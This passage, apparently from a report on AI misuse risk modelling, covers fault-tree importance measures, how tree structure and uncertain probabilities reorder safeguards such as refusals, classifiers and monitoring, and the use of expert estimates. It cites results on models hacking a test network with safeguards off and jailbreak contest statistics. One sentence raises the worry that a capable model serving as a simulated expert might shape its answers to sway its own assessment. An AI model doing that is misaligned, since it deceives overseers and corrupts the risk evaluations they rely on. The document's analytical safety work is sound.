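| Weaponization (preparing the attack software) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (the final theft or damage) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

No phase was a bottleneck in all 13 attacks. Installation was a bottleneck in only two, so even if every attack needed it, it would usually be a chokepoint without being a bottleneck. The averages are rough because they rest on ten people from one company and a few unusual cases. Leaving out SolarWinds alone lowers the share for actions on objectives from 18 to 11 percent.

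These shares can't go straight into a fault tree, because costs add while probabilities multiply. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with the average cost profile would still cost 64 percent as much as before. If AI raised the probability of a necessary step from 0.1 to 1, success would be ten times as likely. A cheaper attack increases the risk only if it draws in people who couldn't afford it before or lets existing attackers strike more often, and an analyst needs separate evidence for that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost, and suggests that likelihood may be the more universal way to find bottlenecks across different kinds of risk. Likelihoods are also the input a fault tree requires.

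Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection, where it scored 40 percent. The researchers consider this skill most relevant to installation and command and control, which together took less than 10 percent of the resources in the expert survey. The model was therefore most capable in the phases where attackers had the fewest resources to save, though it also scored 30 percent on developing malware, which is relevant to the phase that took the most resources. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

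### Bottlenecks that expire

Such conclusions now go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

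In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network's builders had reviewed its security design and, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), had not planted a route into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to compromise the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models did so in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

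The conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with the safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

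Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this one network but much weaker evidence about others, particularly defended ones. If the runs were independent, a true success rate below 78 percent on this network would produce such a streak less than 5 percent of the time. Irregular, a company that also tests models for hacking ability, used a wider range of challenges and found a large but less complete improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, shows that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, so some bottlenecks remain.

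Wisakanto and colleagues had warned that AI systems could create failure paths missing from an analyst's diagram, and in the AISI test the models found routes on Zero Energy that the designers hadn't put there. An analyst who tests a supposed chokepoint by asking human experts for ways round it should probably now ask a capable model as well.

A step can stop being a bottleneck and still be a chokepoint. In the example, suppose a new generation of models, including the open ones, raises the misuser's chance of carrying out the remaining work (K) from 0.1 to 0.8. Every route still needs K, so its FV stays at 1, but its RAW falls from 10 to 1.25 because the step now stops few attempts. The probability of harm rises eightfold, to about 0.01.

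The FV of the other five events doesn't change either, because K multiplies every route equally. A company that published only FV scores would issue the same list before and after its risk grew eightfold. This is another reason to also publish the probabilities, with the date of each estimate and the models the testers used.

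## How the drawing of the tree changes the ranking

Two analysts who agree on all the facts may still draw different trees, because they have to decide how finely to split events, which events to merge and which routes to leave out. Splitting and merging can change the importance scores without changing the probability of harm, whereas in the last example the risk grew eightfold while every FV stayed the same. Leaving out a route usually changes both the scores and the probability.

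### Splitting an event

Suppose an analyst replaces W, access to a comparable model without safeguards, with two independent routes. The misuser can download an open model (W1, probability 0.03) or get a stolen copy of a closed one (W2, probability 0.0206). An OR gate joins the two, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.9794, which is 0.05, as before. The probability of harm also stays at 0.001285.

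| Event | Probability | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W as a single event | 0.05 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 0.0197 |
| W1: open model | 0.03 | 0.45 | 15.6 | 0.0193 |
| W2: stolen model | 0.0206 | 0.31 | 15.6 | 0.0191 |

FV falls because closing one route leaves the other open. RAW doesn't change, since either route is enough to give the misuser all the help that W did. The two FVs add up to 0.76 instead of 0.77 because in a few attempts both routes are open, and closing only one would not prevent the harm.

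If the analyst splits W into four equally likely routes, each route has an FV of 0.19 and ranks below the refusals, the classifier and the monitoring, which each have an FV of 0.22. W ranked above all three when it was a single event.

Splitting works differently under an AND gate. Suppose the analyst divides the remaining work (K) into two necessary steps that each succeed 31.6 percent of the time, so both succeed 10 percent of the time. Each step has the same FV as K, 1, but a RAW of 3.2 instead of 10. Supplier screening, with a RAW of 5, now ranks above both steps by RAW.

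### Merging events

Now suppose the analyst combines R and C into one event, "the request gets past both the refusals and the classifier", with a probability of 0.03. Its FV is 0.22, the same as for R and C separately. If the merged event is certain, the probability of harm rises to

0.2 × 0.1 × [1 − (0.95 × 0.5)] = 0.0105,

which gives a RAW of 8.2. Separately, R had a RAW of 1.5 and C had 3.0. The merged event therefore ranks above supplier screening, although both of its parts ranked below it.

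The higher RAW is correct as a measure of what happens if the company loses both safeguards at once. If the only data come from tests of the complete product, which measure R and C together, the tree can represent them only as the merged event.

*Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) gives general rules for groups of events under the same gate. Under an OR gate, the group's FV is the sum of the parts' FVs, though this is exact only under the rare-event approximation, and its RAW equals that of each part. Under an AND gate, the group's FV equals that of each part. Its RAW follows from the earlier formula, RAW = 1 + FV × (1/p − 1). Merging the parts leaves FV unchanged and makes p smaller, so RAW rises.

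In short, splitting under an OR gate dilutes FV, and merging under an AND gate inflates RAW.

### Slipping under a threshold

These effects matter most when a rule uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a regulator requires extra testing for any event with an FV of at least 0.05 or a RAW of at least 2. The classifier has an FV of 0.22 and a RAW of 3.0, so it exceeds both thresholds.

The company then redraws its tree, dividing the classifier's failure into five independent and equally likely causes, such as unusual languages or coded wording. Each cause has an FV of 0.04, which is below the FV threshold, but a RAW of 3.0, which is above the RAW threshold. So the company redraws the classifier as two filters that must both miss the request for the classifier to fail, and gives each filter four possible causes of failure. Each of these eight causes has an FV of just under 0.05 and a RAW of 1.5, so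 none needs extra testing, although the classifier as a whole still fails in one attempt in ten.

This can happen without dishonesty, since engineers may add the most detail where they know the system best. A lower threshold for smaller parts makes the problem less likely. EPRI once suggested an FV threshold of 0.05 for a whole nuclear system and 0.005 for a single component. At 0.005, the company would have to split its classifier into 43 equally likely causes before all of them fell below the threshold.

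Fixed cut-offs also appear in AI risk modelling. In their work on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues don't estimate how much AI helps with a step that succeeds more than 85 percent of the time without it. A necessary step with a success rate of 70 percent would get an estimate. If an analyst divided it into three equal steps of about 89 percent, none of them would get one, even though AI could still raise the overall chance of success from 70 percent to as much as 100 percent. The 10 percent cut-off that Rodriguez and colleagues use for bottlenecks has the same weakness, because a phase that takes 36 percent no longer counts as a bottleneck if an analyst divides it into four steps of 9 percent each.

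### Scoring a whole safeguard

The remedy is to score the whole safeguard as a group. In the example, the analyst calculates FV by making all eight classifier events impossible together, and RAW by assuming the classifier has failed completely. This gives an FV of 0.22 and a RAW of 3.0, however many events the drawing contains.

Borgonovo quotes the same advice from Cheok and colleagues, who say that all the basic events for the affected ways a component can fail should form one group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 warns that every element of a system can score as unimportant on its own even when the system as a whole is important. It allows either a suitable group measure or component thresholds that account for the combined effect, but notes that no definition of group importance is widely accepted.

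Borgonovo argues that Birnbaum importance has no group version, because it is a rate of change in a single probability. If a safeguard has its own branch of the tree, an analyst can still calculate its Birnbaum importance by treating the gate at the top of that branch as one event. This restores the classifier's original score of 0.00285.

Grouping is harder when safeguards share a weakness. In the earlier case, a gap in the training data defeats both the refusals and the classifier in 3 percent of attempts. The gap is one of the ways the classifier can fail, so it belongs in the classifier's group. But an analyst who sets every event in that group to certain also disables the refusals and gets a RAW of 6.7, whereas switching off only the classifier would raise the risk by a factor of 2.6. Borgonovo cites advice from the nuclear analyst C. L. Smith that applies here, which is to adjust the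 common-cause probabilities as well when assuming that a component is out of service.

### How much detail to include

Murray and colleagues see several advantages in a more detailed model. Narrow events are easier for experts to estimate and to match to a single AI benchmark, and the results show more clearly which steps matter. But detail takes time and can reduce accuracy. An expert asked whether a government's hackers would get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they do. A model that lists particular ways in will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that their combined estimates describe no possible attack.

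They use five rules of thumb:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model covers every way AI could affect it.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Leave out steps that help but aren't necessary.
- Leave out steps that can fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers.
- Don't split a step if choosing the parts would add more error than it removes, which is typical when data exist on the overall result but not on how it comes about.

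These rules are sensible for estimating a total, but they aren't designed to give the even level of detail that a ranking of single events would need. The first rule tends to split a step into many parts when AI can affect it in many ways. If those parts are alternatives, each will have a low FV, so the steps that AI changes most could look the least important.

The drawing can also affect the probabilities people supply. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, a reprint of work from 1978, found that people, even experienced garage mechanics, barely noticed when a fault tree left out whole branches. People also considered a branch more important when they saw it in two pieces. For example, experts who give W a probability of 0.05 as a single event might give W1 and W2 0.04 each, which would raise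 the calculated probability of harm by 44 percent. Splitting W would lower the FV of each route but exaggerate the importance of the two together.

Evidence on many AI risks is sparse or biased. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that a complex model built on such evidence could give a "false sense of accuracy" and depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Simpler models might be more stable and easier to interpret.

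One reason is that a tree with more events has more pairs of events that might be related. The example tree has 15 pairs, and the 33-event version from earlier has 528. Most current models treat all such pairs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, partly because AI abilities tend to improve together. Merging events can help. If testers measure how often requests get past both the refusals and the classifier, their figure already includes the effect of any shared weakness, so nobody has to estimate it separately.

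The workshop didn't settle on a right level of detail, and Jackson and colleagues' research priorities include criteria for choosing one. They also suggest that modellers could share standard components. In cybersecurity, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods could be a starting point, but biological risk has no equivalent. If companies used the same components, their importance scores would be easier to compare, even if the level of detail was somewhat arbitrary.

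### Allowing for routes left out

An analyst can allow for unknown routes with a leak term, an extra input to an OR gate that stands for every cause the model doesn't list. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that leak terms are important but set them to zero to keep their first models simple, and they don't claim to have included every route.

Setting a leak term to zero makes the total too low. Whether it also changes the ranking depends on where the leak belongs in the tree. A leak at the top covers ways of causing the harm that need none of the example's six events. Leaving it out doesn't change the order, as with the independent missed route in the first section.

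A leak lower in the tree can change the ranking. If misusers have unlisted ways of getting useful help, the leak belongs under the gate that already joins W to the company's model. A leak of 0.01 raises the probability of harm by 15 percent but doesn't change the ranking by RAW. A leak of 0.04 lowers the RAW of W from 15.6 to 9.8, and the remaining work (K), at 10, takes first place. Nobody can measure a leak directly, but an analyst can try several values at each OR gate and report how large the leak must be to change the ranking.

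### Comparing several models

As mentioned in the first section, Jackson and colleagues propose building several models and checking whether they rank interventions in the same order, even if their totals differ. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may be more useful for decisions than accurate totals.

Such agreement is plausible, but they don't test for it on real models. The example tree shows when the agreement holds. The table shows how much halving S, W or M reduces the probability of harm in three versions of the tree. The last version adds the route, described in the first section, that only monitoring can stop.

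| Version | Probability of harm | Halve S | Halve W | Halve M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0013 | 0.00064 | 0.00049 | 0.00014 |
| K raised from 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.0103 | 0.0051 | 0.0039 | 0.0011 |
| Extra route that only monitoring stops | 0.0063 | 0.00064 | 0.00049 | 0.0026 |

Raising K makes the total eight times as high but keeps the order, because K multiplies every route equally. Adding the extra route makes the total only five times as high but moves monitoring from last place to first. How much the models' totals differ is therefore a poor guide to whether the ranking will hold. A better guide is whether the models differ on something that affects all the interventions equally.

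Two trees that differ only in how they split and merge the same events must give the same result for halving the classifier's failure rate, even if their FV and RAW scores look quite different. This is a good reason to compare interventions instead of scores, but because the trees have to agree, their agreement is not evidence for the ranking. Testing a ranking requires models that differ in their routes, probabilities or dependencies.

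Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do, with more weight on those that predict best. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but there is no such record for catastrophic misuse of AI, as Jackson and colleagues point out. The weights would therefore have to come from judgment.

### When one event influences another

The comparison of a fault tree and a Bayesian network by Gansch and colleagues is a partial test of whether different models agree. The first section mentioned that hidden objects rise from third to first place by Birnbaum importance when the model allows for dependence. The order by RRW hardly changes. (The Birnbaum scores are in ten-thousandths.)

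| Condition | Birnbaum, fault tree | Birnbaum, network | RRW, fault tree | RRW, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant objects | 3.92 | 3.52 | infinite | 2.31 |
| Small objects | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Hidden objects | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | infinite | 3.59 |

In both models, RRW ranks dense traffic and distance highest and hidden objects lowest. Whether two models produce the same ranking can therefore depend on the importance measure.

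Gansch and colleagues attribute the higher Birnbaum score of hidden objects to confounding, in which a common cause makes two things appear more closely linked than they are. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and also makes the second sensor more likely to fail. The traffic therefore accounts for part of the increase in misses when objects are hidden.

Comparing two estimates separates the two effects. The first is based on situations in which objects happen not to be heavily hidden, and it gives an RRW of 1.33. The second removes heavy hiding but leaves the traffic as it was, and it gives 1.20. In terms of FV, the first estimate implies that preventing heavy hiding would remove 25 percent of misses, but the true figure in the model is 17 percent.

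A misuser's skill could make failures of AI safeguards correlated in the same way. Suppose a fifth of serious attempts come from skilled misusers, who get past the classifier 30 percent of the time and manage the remaining work 40 percent of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 5 and 2.5 percent. The averages for C and K are both still 0.1, but the probability of harm rises from 0.001285 to 0.0017 because people who get past the classifier are now more likely to manage the remaining work. A perfect classifier would now remove 42 percent of the harm, up from 22 percent.

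An analyst with only incident records might instead compare the number of attempts the classifier would have stopped with the total number of attempts, and conclude that a perfect classifier removes 51 percent of the harm. This figure is too high because the classifier mostly stops unskilled misusers, who would usually have failed anyway. The same comparison gives the correct figure of 42 percent for the refusals if skill doesn't affect them. The company would then rank its classifier above its refusals, although perfecting either one would prevent the same amount of harm.

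## How uncertain probabilities reverse the ranking

Two analysts who draw the same tree can rank its events differently if they disagree about the probabilities. In the example tree, they would probably disagree most about W, the chance that a misuser gets a comparable model without safeguards. If W is 0.05, its FV is 0.77, while the refusals, the classifier and the monitoring each have an FV of 0.22.

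Suppose an analyst believes W is either 0.005 or 0.095, with equal probability. The mean is still 0.05, so the next misuser still has a 5 percent chance of getting an unprotected model. Over a thousand attempts, though, the uncertainty about W greatly changes the range of likely totals. If W is definitely 0.05, about 50 misusers will get the model, give or take 14. If W is either 0.005 or 0.095, the number will be near 5 or near 95, and almost certainly not 50.

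Risk analysts call the variation around 50 aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome. The doubt about W is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true value of a probability. Chance variation tends to average out over many attempts, but the doubt about W remains until somebody collects evidence.

### A reversal that the average hides

Write Q for the probability that all three of the company's safeguards fail, which is 0.015. From the definition of FV,

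FV of W = W × (1 − Q) / (W + Q − WQ)

FV of R, C or M = Q × (1 − W) / (W + Q − WQ).

S and K cancel out. The denominators are the same, so W ranks higher when W − WQ is greater than Q − WQ, which is when W is greater than Q. W therefore ranks above the company's safeguards exactly when its probability exceeds 0.015.

| Value of W | FV of W | FV of R, C or M | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
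| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00040 |
| 0.05 (the mean) | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.00129 |
| 0.095 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.00217 |

W leads by a wide margin at the mean, but there is an even chance that the true order is reversed. Averaging the FVs in the first and last rows gives 0.55 for W and 0.44 for each safeguard. This lead is narrower than the one at the mean because FV is a ratio and doesn't rise in proportion to W.

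The ranking can be certain even when the total probability of harm is not. If K, the misuser's chance of carrying out the remaining work, is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the total is nine times higher at the larger value, but all six FVs stay the same, as in the earlier example with K. A small uncertainty in the total can also come with an uncertain ranking. If W is either 0.014 or 0.016, the total varies by only 7 percent, but the order of W and the company's safeguards depends on which value is correct. This reversal hardly matters, because their FVs are nearly equal in both cases.

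### When two safeguards share an unknown

So far only one probability has been uncertain. Now take two safeguards that must both fail, and suppose each has a failure probability that is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, with a mean of 0.1. If the two unknowns are separate, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on average. If the safeguards share a single unknown failure probability, perhaps because both use the same new kind of classifier, the average is

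(0.01² + 0.19²) / 2 = 0.0181.

This is 81 percent higher, although each safeguard still fails one time in ten on average. The high value raises the average far more than the low value reduces it. With three such safeguards, the average is 3.4 times what an analyst would get by multiplying the means, so the error grows as the company adds safeguards.

Here the safeguards fail independently once the analyst knows the true probability, so testing can remove the problem. By contrast, the shared weakness in the earlier sections was an event that defeated both safeguards in the same attempt, and it would remain after any amount of testing until somebody fixed it.

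Nuclear analysts have known about this for decades. Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, cite a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan for the rule that identical components need a single shared failure rate. AI safeguards are rarely identical, but the same uncertainty can affect several of them. For example, an analyst who underestimates how skilled misusers are at jailbreaking will probably set both R and C too low.

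### Sampling the ranks

With more than a few uncertain probabilities, an analyst can use random sampling, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, to see how firm a ranking is:

1. Give each uncertain probability a distribution that describes how plausible its possible values are.
2. Draw one value for each, using the same draw wherever events share an unknown.
3. Calculate the importance scores and rank the events.
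4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often each event takes each rank and how often it beats each of the others.

*Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (Borgonovo, 2008) tabulates, for each pair of events, the share of samples in which one outranks the other. If an event ranks higher in the usual calculation and also in nearly all the samples, the analyst can trust that part of the ranking. A share near 50 percent means the data don't establish which event ranks higher, and a share below 50 percent means most samples reverse the usual order.

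The test case was a large coolant leak at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. The model has 44 basic events and 289 minimal cut sets, and Borgonovo drew 4,096 samples. Each event's probability had an error factor of 10, meaning its 95th percentile was ten times its median.

The RAW ranking was mostly stable. The events tied for first place stayed there in every sample, and the lowest-ranked events stayed at the bottom. Only events in the middle changed places, and some had a 30 percent chance of overtaking others ranked above them. Under FV, no event's rank was certain. The event in first place had a 28 to 46 percent chance of falling below each of six others, and the event in eighth place ranked above the one in eleventh in only 49 percent of samples.

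Borgonovo also sorted the events into categories of significance, using cut-offs for FV and RAW. For eight events, the most likely category was lower than the one the usual calculation gave. One had an FV of 0.062, above the cut-off of 0.05, but fell below the cut-off in 73 percent of samples. This is probably partly because the distributions were lognormal, with a long tail of high values that raises the mean. With an error factor of 10, a lognormal value is below its mean about 76 percent of the time, so a calculation that uses means tends to give a higher score than most samples do.

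The same would apply to W. If it had a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and an error factor of 10, it would exceed 0.015 in about 56 percent of samples. W would then have only a slightly better than even chance of ranking above the company's safeguards, despite the wide gap between the FVs of 0.77 and 0.22 at the mean.

Pairwise probabilities don't always produce a single order. Suppose event A has a score of 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, event B always has a score of 2, and event C has a score of 1 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise. If the scores are independent, A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, but C beats A 64 percent of the time. An analyst who finds a cycle like this should report the three as tied.

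Sampling also requires distributions, which an analyst may have no good basis for choosing. *Component ranking by Birnbaum importance in presence of epistemic uncertainty* proposes using possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing ignorance. The paper warns that neglecting uncertainty can produce a wrong ranking that errs on the unsafe side. A simpler option is to use plain ranges. If W could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.095, its FV lies between 0.25 and 0.86, and that of each company safeguard lies between 0.13 and 0.75. These ranges overlap so much that the order should be left open.

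### Epistemic RAW

Borgonovo and Smith instead keep a single score for each event. Their epistemic RAW, or ERAW, is the average probability of harm when the event is certain, divided by the average probability of harm. The analyst takes both averages over the uncertain inputs before dividing.

For W, ordinary RAW is 50 if the true probability is 0.005 and 9.2 if it is 0.095. The average of those two scores is about 30, but ERAW is 15.6, the same as ordinary RAW at the mean probability. Borgonovo and Smith prove that ERAW and RAW agree under certain conditions, mainly that each unknown affects only one event, the unknowns are independent, and the analyst calculates ordinary RAW from mean values.

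RAW and ERAW can differ when the safeguards' failure probabilities depend on the same unknown. For the pair of safeguards above, the ordinary calculation gives each a RAW of 0.1/0.01 = 10, while ERAW is 0.1/0.0181 ≈ 5.5. Losing one safeguard raises the risk by a smaller factor under ERAW because the risk with both in place is already 0.0181 rather than 0.01.

The ratio of 5.5 applies when the company switches one safeguard off. If the company instead learns that a misuser got past that safeguard, the failure is evidence that the shared probability is the higher one. The expected failure rate of the other safeguard then rises from 0.1 to 0.181, and the ratio goes back up to 10. Borgonovo and Smith describe this kind of updating but say that analysts don't usually do it when they calculate RAW. Leaving it out is fine for planning maintenance, but a company responding to a real incident should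 include it.

ERAW was tested with 10,000 samples on a model of a NASA lunar mission that had 872 basic events and about 4,500 minimal cut sets. When the unknowns were independent, RAW and ERAW agreed apart from small numerical errors. One event scored 10.6 by RAW and 10.5 by ERAW. When the model allowed for shared unknowns, that event's ERAW rose to 15.9.

Of the 872 events, 479 had no effect on the risk, and 51 were single points of failure, which ranked first by both measures. Among the other 342 events, 322 changed rank, by an average of 13 places. Borgonovo and Smith conclude that RAW reliably identifies the most important events and that analysts need to check the rest one by one. However, the top ranks were stable because a single point of failure makes the loss certain and so always gets the highest possible RAW. The example tree has no single point of failure for the harm, so an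 AI company with a similar tree couldn't count on its top ranks being as stable.

### Which unknown to measure first

The most important safeguard is often not the one whose probability is most worth measuring. Supplier screening has an FV of 1, but if a regulator has already tested suppliers thoroughly, another test would add little. W has a lower FV, but its probability is much less certain, so measuring it could be more useful.

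Several methods rank uncertain inputs by how much they contribute to uncertainty in the total. Borgonovo's *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure* (2007) introduces one, usually written as delta. The analyst first samples all the inputs to get a distribution for the probability of harm, then gets a second distribution with one input fixed at a single value. Half the area between the two curves measures how much knowing that value would change the analyst's beliefs, from 0 for no change to 1 for curves that don't overlap. Delta is the average of this figure over all the values the input might take.

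Delta compares whole distributions, so it doesn't depend on a single summary such as the variance, and it can also handle correlated inputs. However, it doesn't measure how far the result moves. Suppose W is either 0.005 or 0.095 and M, the monitoring failure rate, is either 0.3 or 0.7, with all four combinations equally likely. Learning the value of either input rules out two of the four possible totals, so the equivalent of delta for such two-valued inputs is 0.5 for both, even though W accounts for 98 percent of the variance in the total. An analyst should therefore also look at the size of the change.

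The methods sometimes agree. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) compares several on a small risk assessment model with independent lognormal inputs, and they all rank the same input first. This suggests that the choice of method may matter little for a simple tree, but it doesn't test whether the input distributions were right.

Even the unknown that contributes most to uncertainty in the total may not be worth measuring if the result wouldn't change anyone's decision. Suppose a regulator can either halve W or halve the classifier's failure rate. The table shows how much each option would lower the probability of harm.

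| True value of W | Halve W | Halve C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 |
| 0.095 | 0.00094 | 0.00014 |
| Average | 0.00049 | 0.00014 |

If the regulator has to choose now, halving W is better on average, as the ranking at the mean indicates. If the regulator could learn the true value first, it could pick the better option in each case and prevent 0.00054 on average, about 10 percent more. The ranking therefore has an even chance of being wrong, but the expected loss from following it is modest because little harm comes through W when W is small.

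Learning K would not help with this choice, even though it could change the total ninefold, because K multiplies both benefits equally. It would help a regulator decide whether the total risk is below a legal limit. Murray and colleagues suggest using their cyberattack models to decide what to study next, by finding either the unknown that does most to raise the upper estimate of risk or the expert disagreement that most influences the result. Both methods help with questions about the total, but for a ranking, the analyst should look for the unknown most likely to change the order by enough to matter.

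### Expert estimates

Expert judgment is the main source of probabilities for several events in an AI misuse tree. Murray and colleagues have experts estimate alone, discuss their reasoning and revise their estimates, which are then combined. For each step of an attack, the experts see a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one a model can solve. They then give a best guess for the step's probability, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Few people know both AI and cyberattacks, and one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

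To check the reviewing process, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that an expert can spot planted errors, but it comes from only one person and does not show that the other nine estimates were accurate.

Murray and colleagues turn the experts' answers into a distribution of risk by drawing every value in a sample from the same expert. This partly solves the problem of shared unknowns. Suppose one expert thinks that R is 0.1 and C is 0.02, while another thinks that R is 0.5 and C is 0.18. The averages are 0.3 and 0.1, as before. Drawing R and C independently from the two experts would give an average joint failure probability of 0.03, but drawing both from the same expert gives 0.046. The second figure is better if the experts really disagree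 about how skilled misusers are.

One expert's estimates can still be too high or too low together. In the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a risk modeller describes the independence of all parameters as a limiting assumption. Copulas, mathematical functions that link separate distributions, could relax this assumption, but experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair of parameters is related, and the modeller doubts that this is worth the extra work. As a simpler check, a company could recalculate the ranking with all its safeguard failure rates at the high end of their ranges, then with all of them at the low end.

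Experts can also be wrong in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most participants made the same error about how soon AI would match a top virology team. Averaging more people's estimates doesn't correct an error that most of them share.

### Simulated experts

Because human experts are scarce, some researchers ask language models for estimates instead. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that this would be cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and reproducible enough to audit. In the Delphi method, a human panel gives estimates in structured rounds.

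Murray and colleagues gave a language model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists, such as a leader of simulated attacks on companies, and averaged the five estimates. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and changed sensibly when the attacker or the defences changed. They closely matched the trend and reasoning of only one of two groups of human experts, and nobody knows which group was right.

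Estimates based on two hacking benchmarks stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That is good agreement for a probability of 60 percent, but not for a rare event such as W. A drop of 3.6 points would lower the probability of W from 5 percent to 1.4 percent, just below the point where the ranking reverses.

Five profiles in one model also share the same training data, so the spread of their answers probably understates the real uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the models making the estimates have the same kind of design as the models being assessed. A more capable model might shape its answers to influence the assessment. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, but they want researchers to validate them and combine them with human oversight.

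### Measured failure rates

A company can measure R, C and M directly, but the number of tests limits how precise the estimates can be. If a classifier misses 10 of 100 independent test attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. With 100 misses in 1,000 attempts, it narrows to about 8 to 12 percent. If the other probabilities are right, even the wider interval wouldn't reverse the order of W and the classifier, because C would have to exceed 33 percent. Uncertainty in W could matter much more. An interval as wide as the one Gray Swan gives for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, 1.2 to 7.8 percent, would extend below the crossover at 1.5 percent.

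A test with no failures, like the one SecureBio reported for the updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't show that R is zero. Zero failures in 100 independent requests would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. If an analyst entered zero for R, the company's three safeguards would all get an FV of 0 and W would get an FV of 1.

Even a very large sample leaves the probability uncertain. If the 5.7 million messages in Gray Swan's contests were independent, the margin of error would be about a hundredth of a percentage point. But the share of participants who succeeded at least once was about nine times the share of messages that succeeded, and an analyst who needs a probability per serious attempt has to decide which figure is closer. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so the analyst should widen it to allow for the difference between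 the test and real misuse.

### Stable rankings that are wrong

Jackson and colleagues report a proposal that researchers could check a misuse model's internal behaviour, since there is no record of catastrophes to test it against. If the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least coherent and less vulnerable to errors in those inputs. They mention two promising ways to test this: sensitivity analysis and the stability of Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that contribute to it. They add that passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the model represents real risk accurately.

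If W and the company's safeguards swap places from one expert to the next, the company shouldn't present either order as a finding. The check is much less informative when the order holds, because some rankings stay the same whatever the inputs. In the example tree, supplier screening is a chokepoint and account monitoring isn't, so screening would rank above monitoring by FV in all of a million sampled sets of inputs.

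Yet adding the missing route from the first section, which only monitoring can stop, reverses that order. The perfectly stable ranking was wrong, and no amount of sampling from the original tree could have revealed the error. An analyst should therefore ask whether any plausible inputs could have changed a stable ranking before relying on it.

Experiments can test parts of the model in a way that checking the ranking's stability can't. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with results from controlled trials, such as studies of how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a challenge. For the example tree, a useful trial would ask volunteers to find an unprotected AI model that can do harmless tasks of comparable difficulty. If 10 of 200 volunteers succeeded, the 95 percent interval for W would run from about 2.4 to 9 percent. The whole interval is above 1.5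 percent, so the trial would support ranking W above the company's safeguards if the volunteers were about as capable and determined as real misusers and the estimate for those safeguards was sound.

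## How nuclear regulators use importance thresholds

Since 2004, US reactor operators have been able to use importance scores to decide which equipment needs the strictest care. These scores depend on how an analyst drew the fault tree and on probabilities that nobody knows exactly, as they would for an AI company. The operators' method therefore includes further checks.

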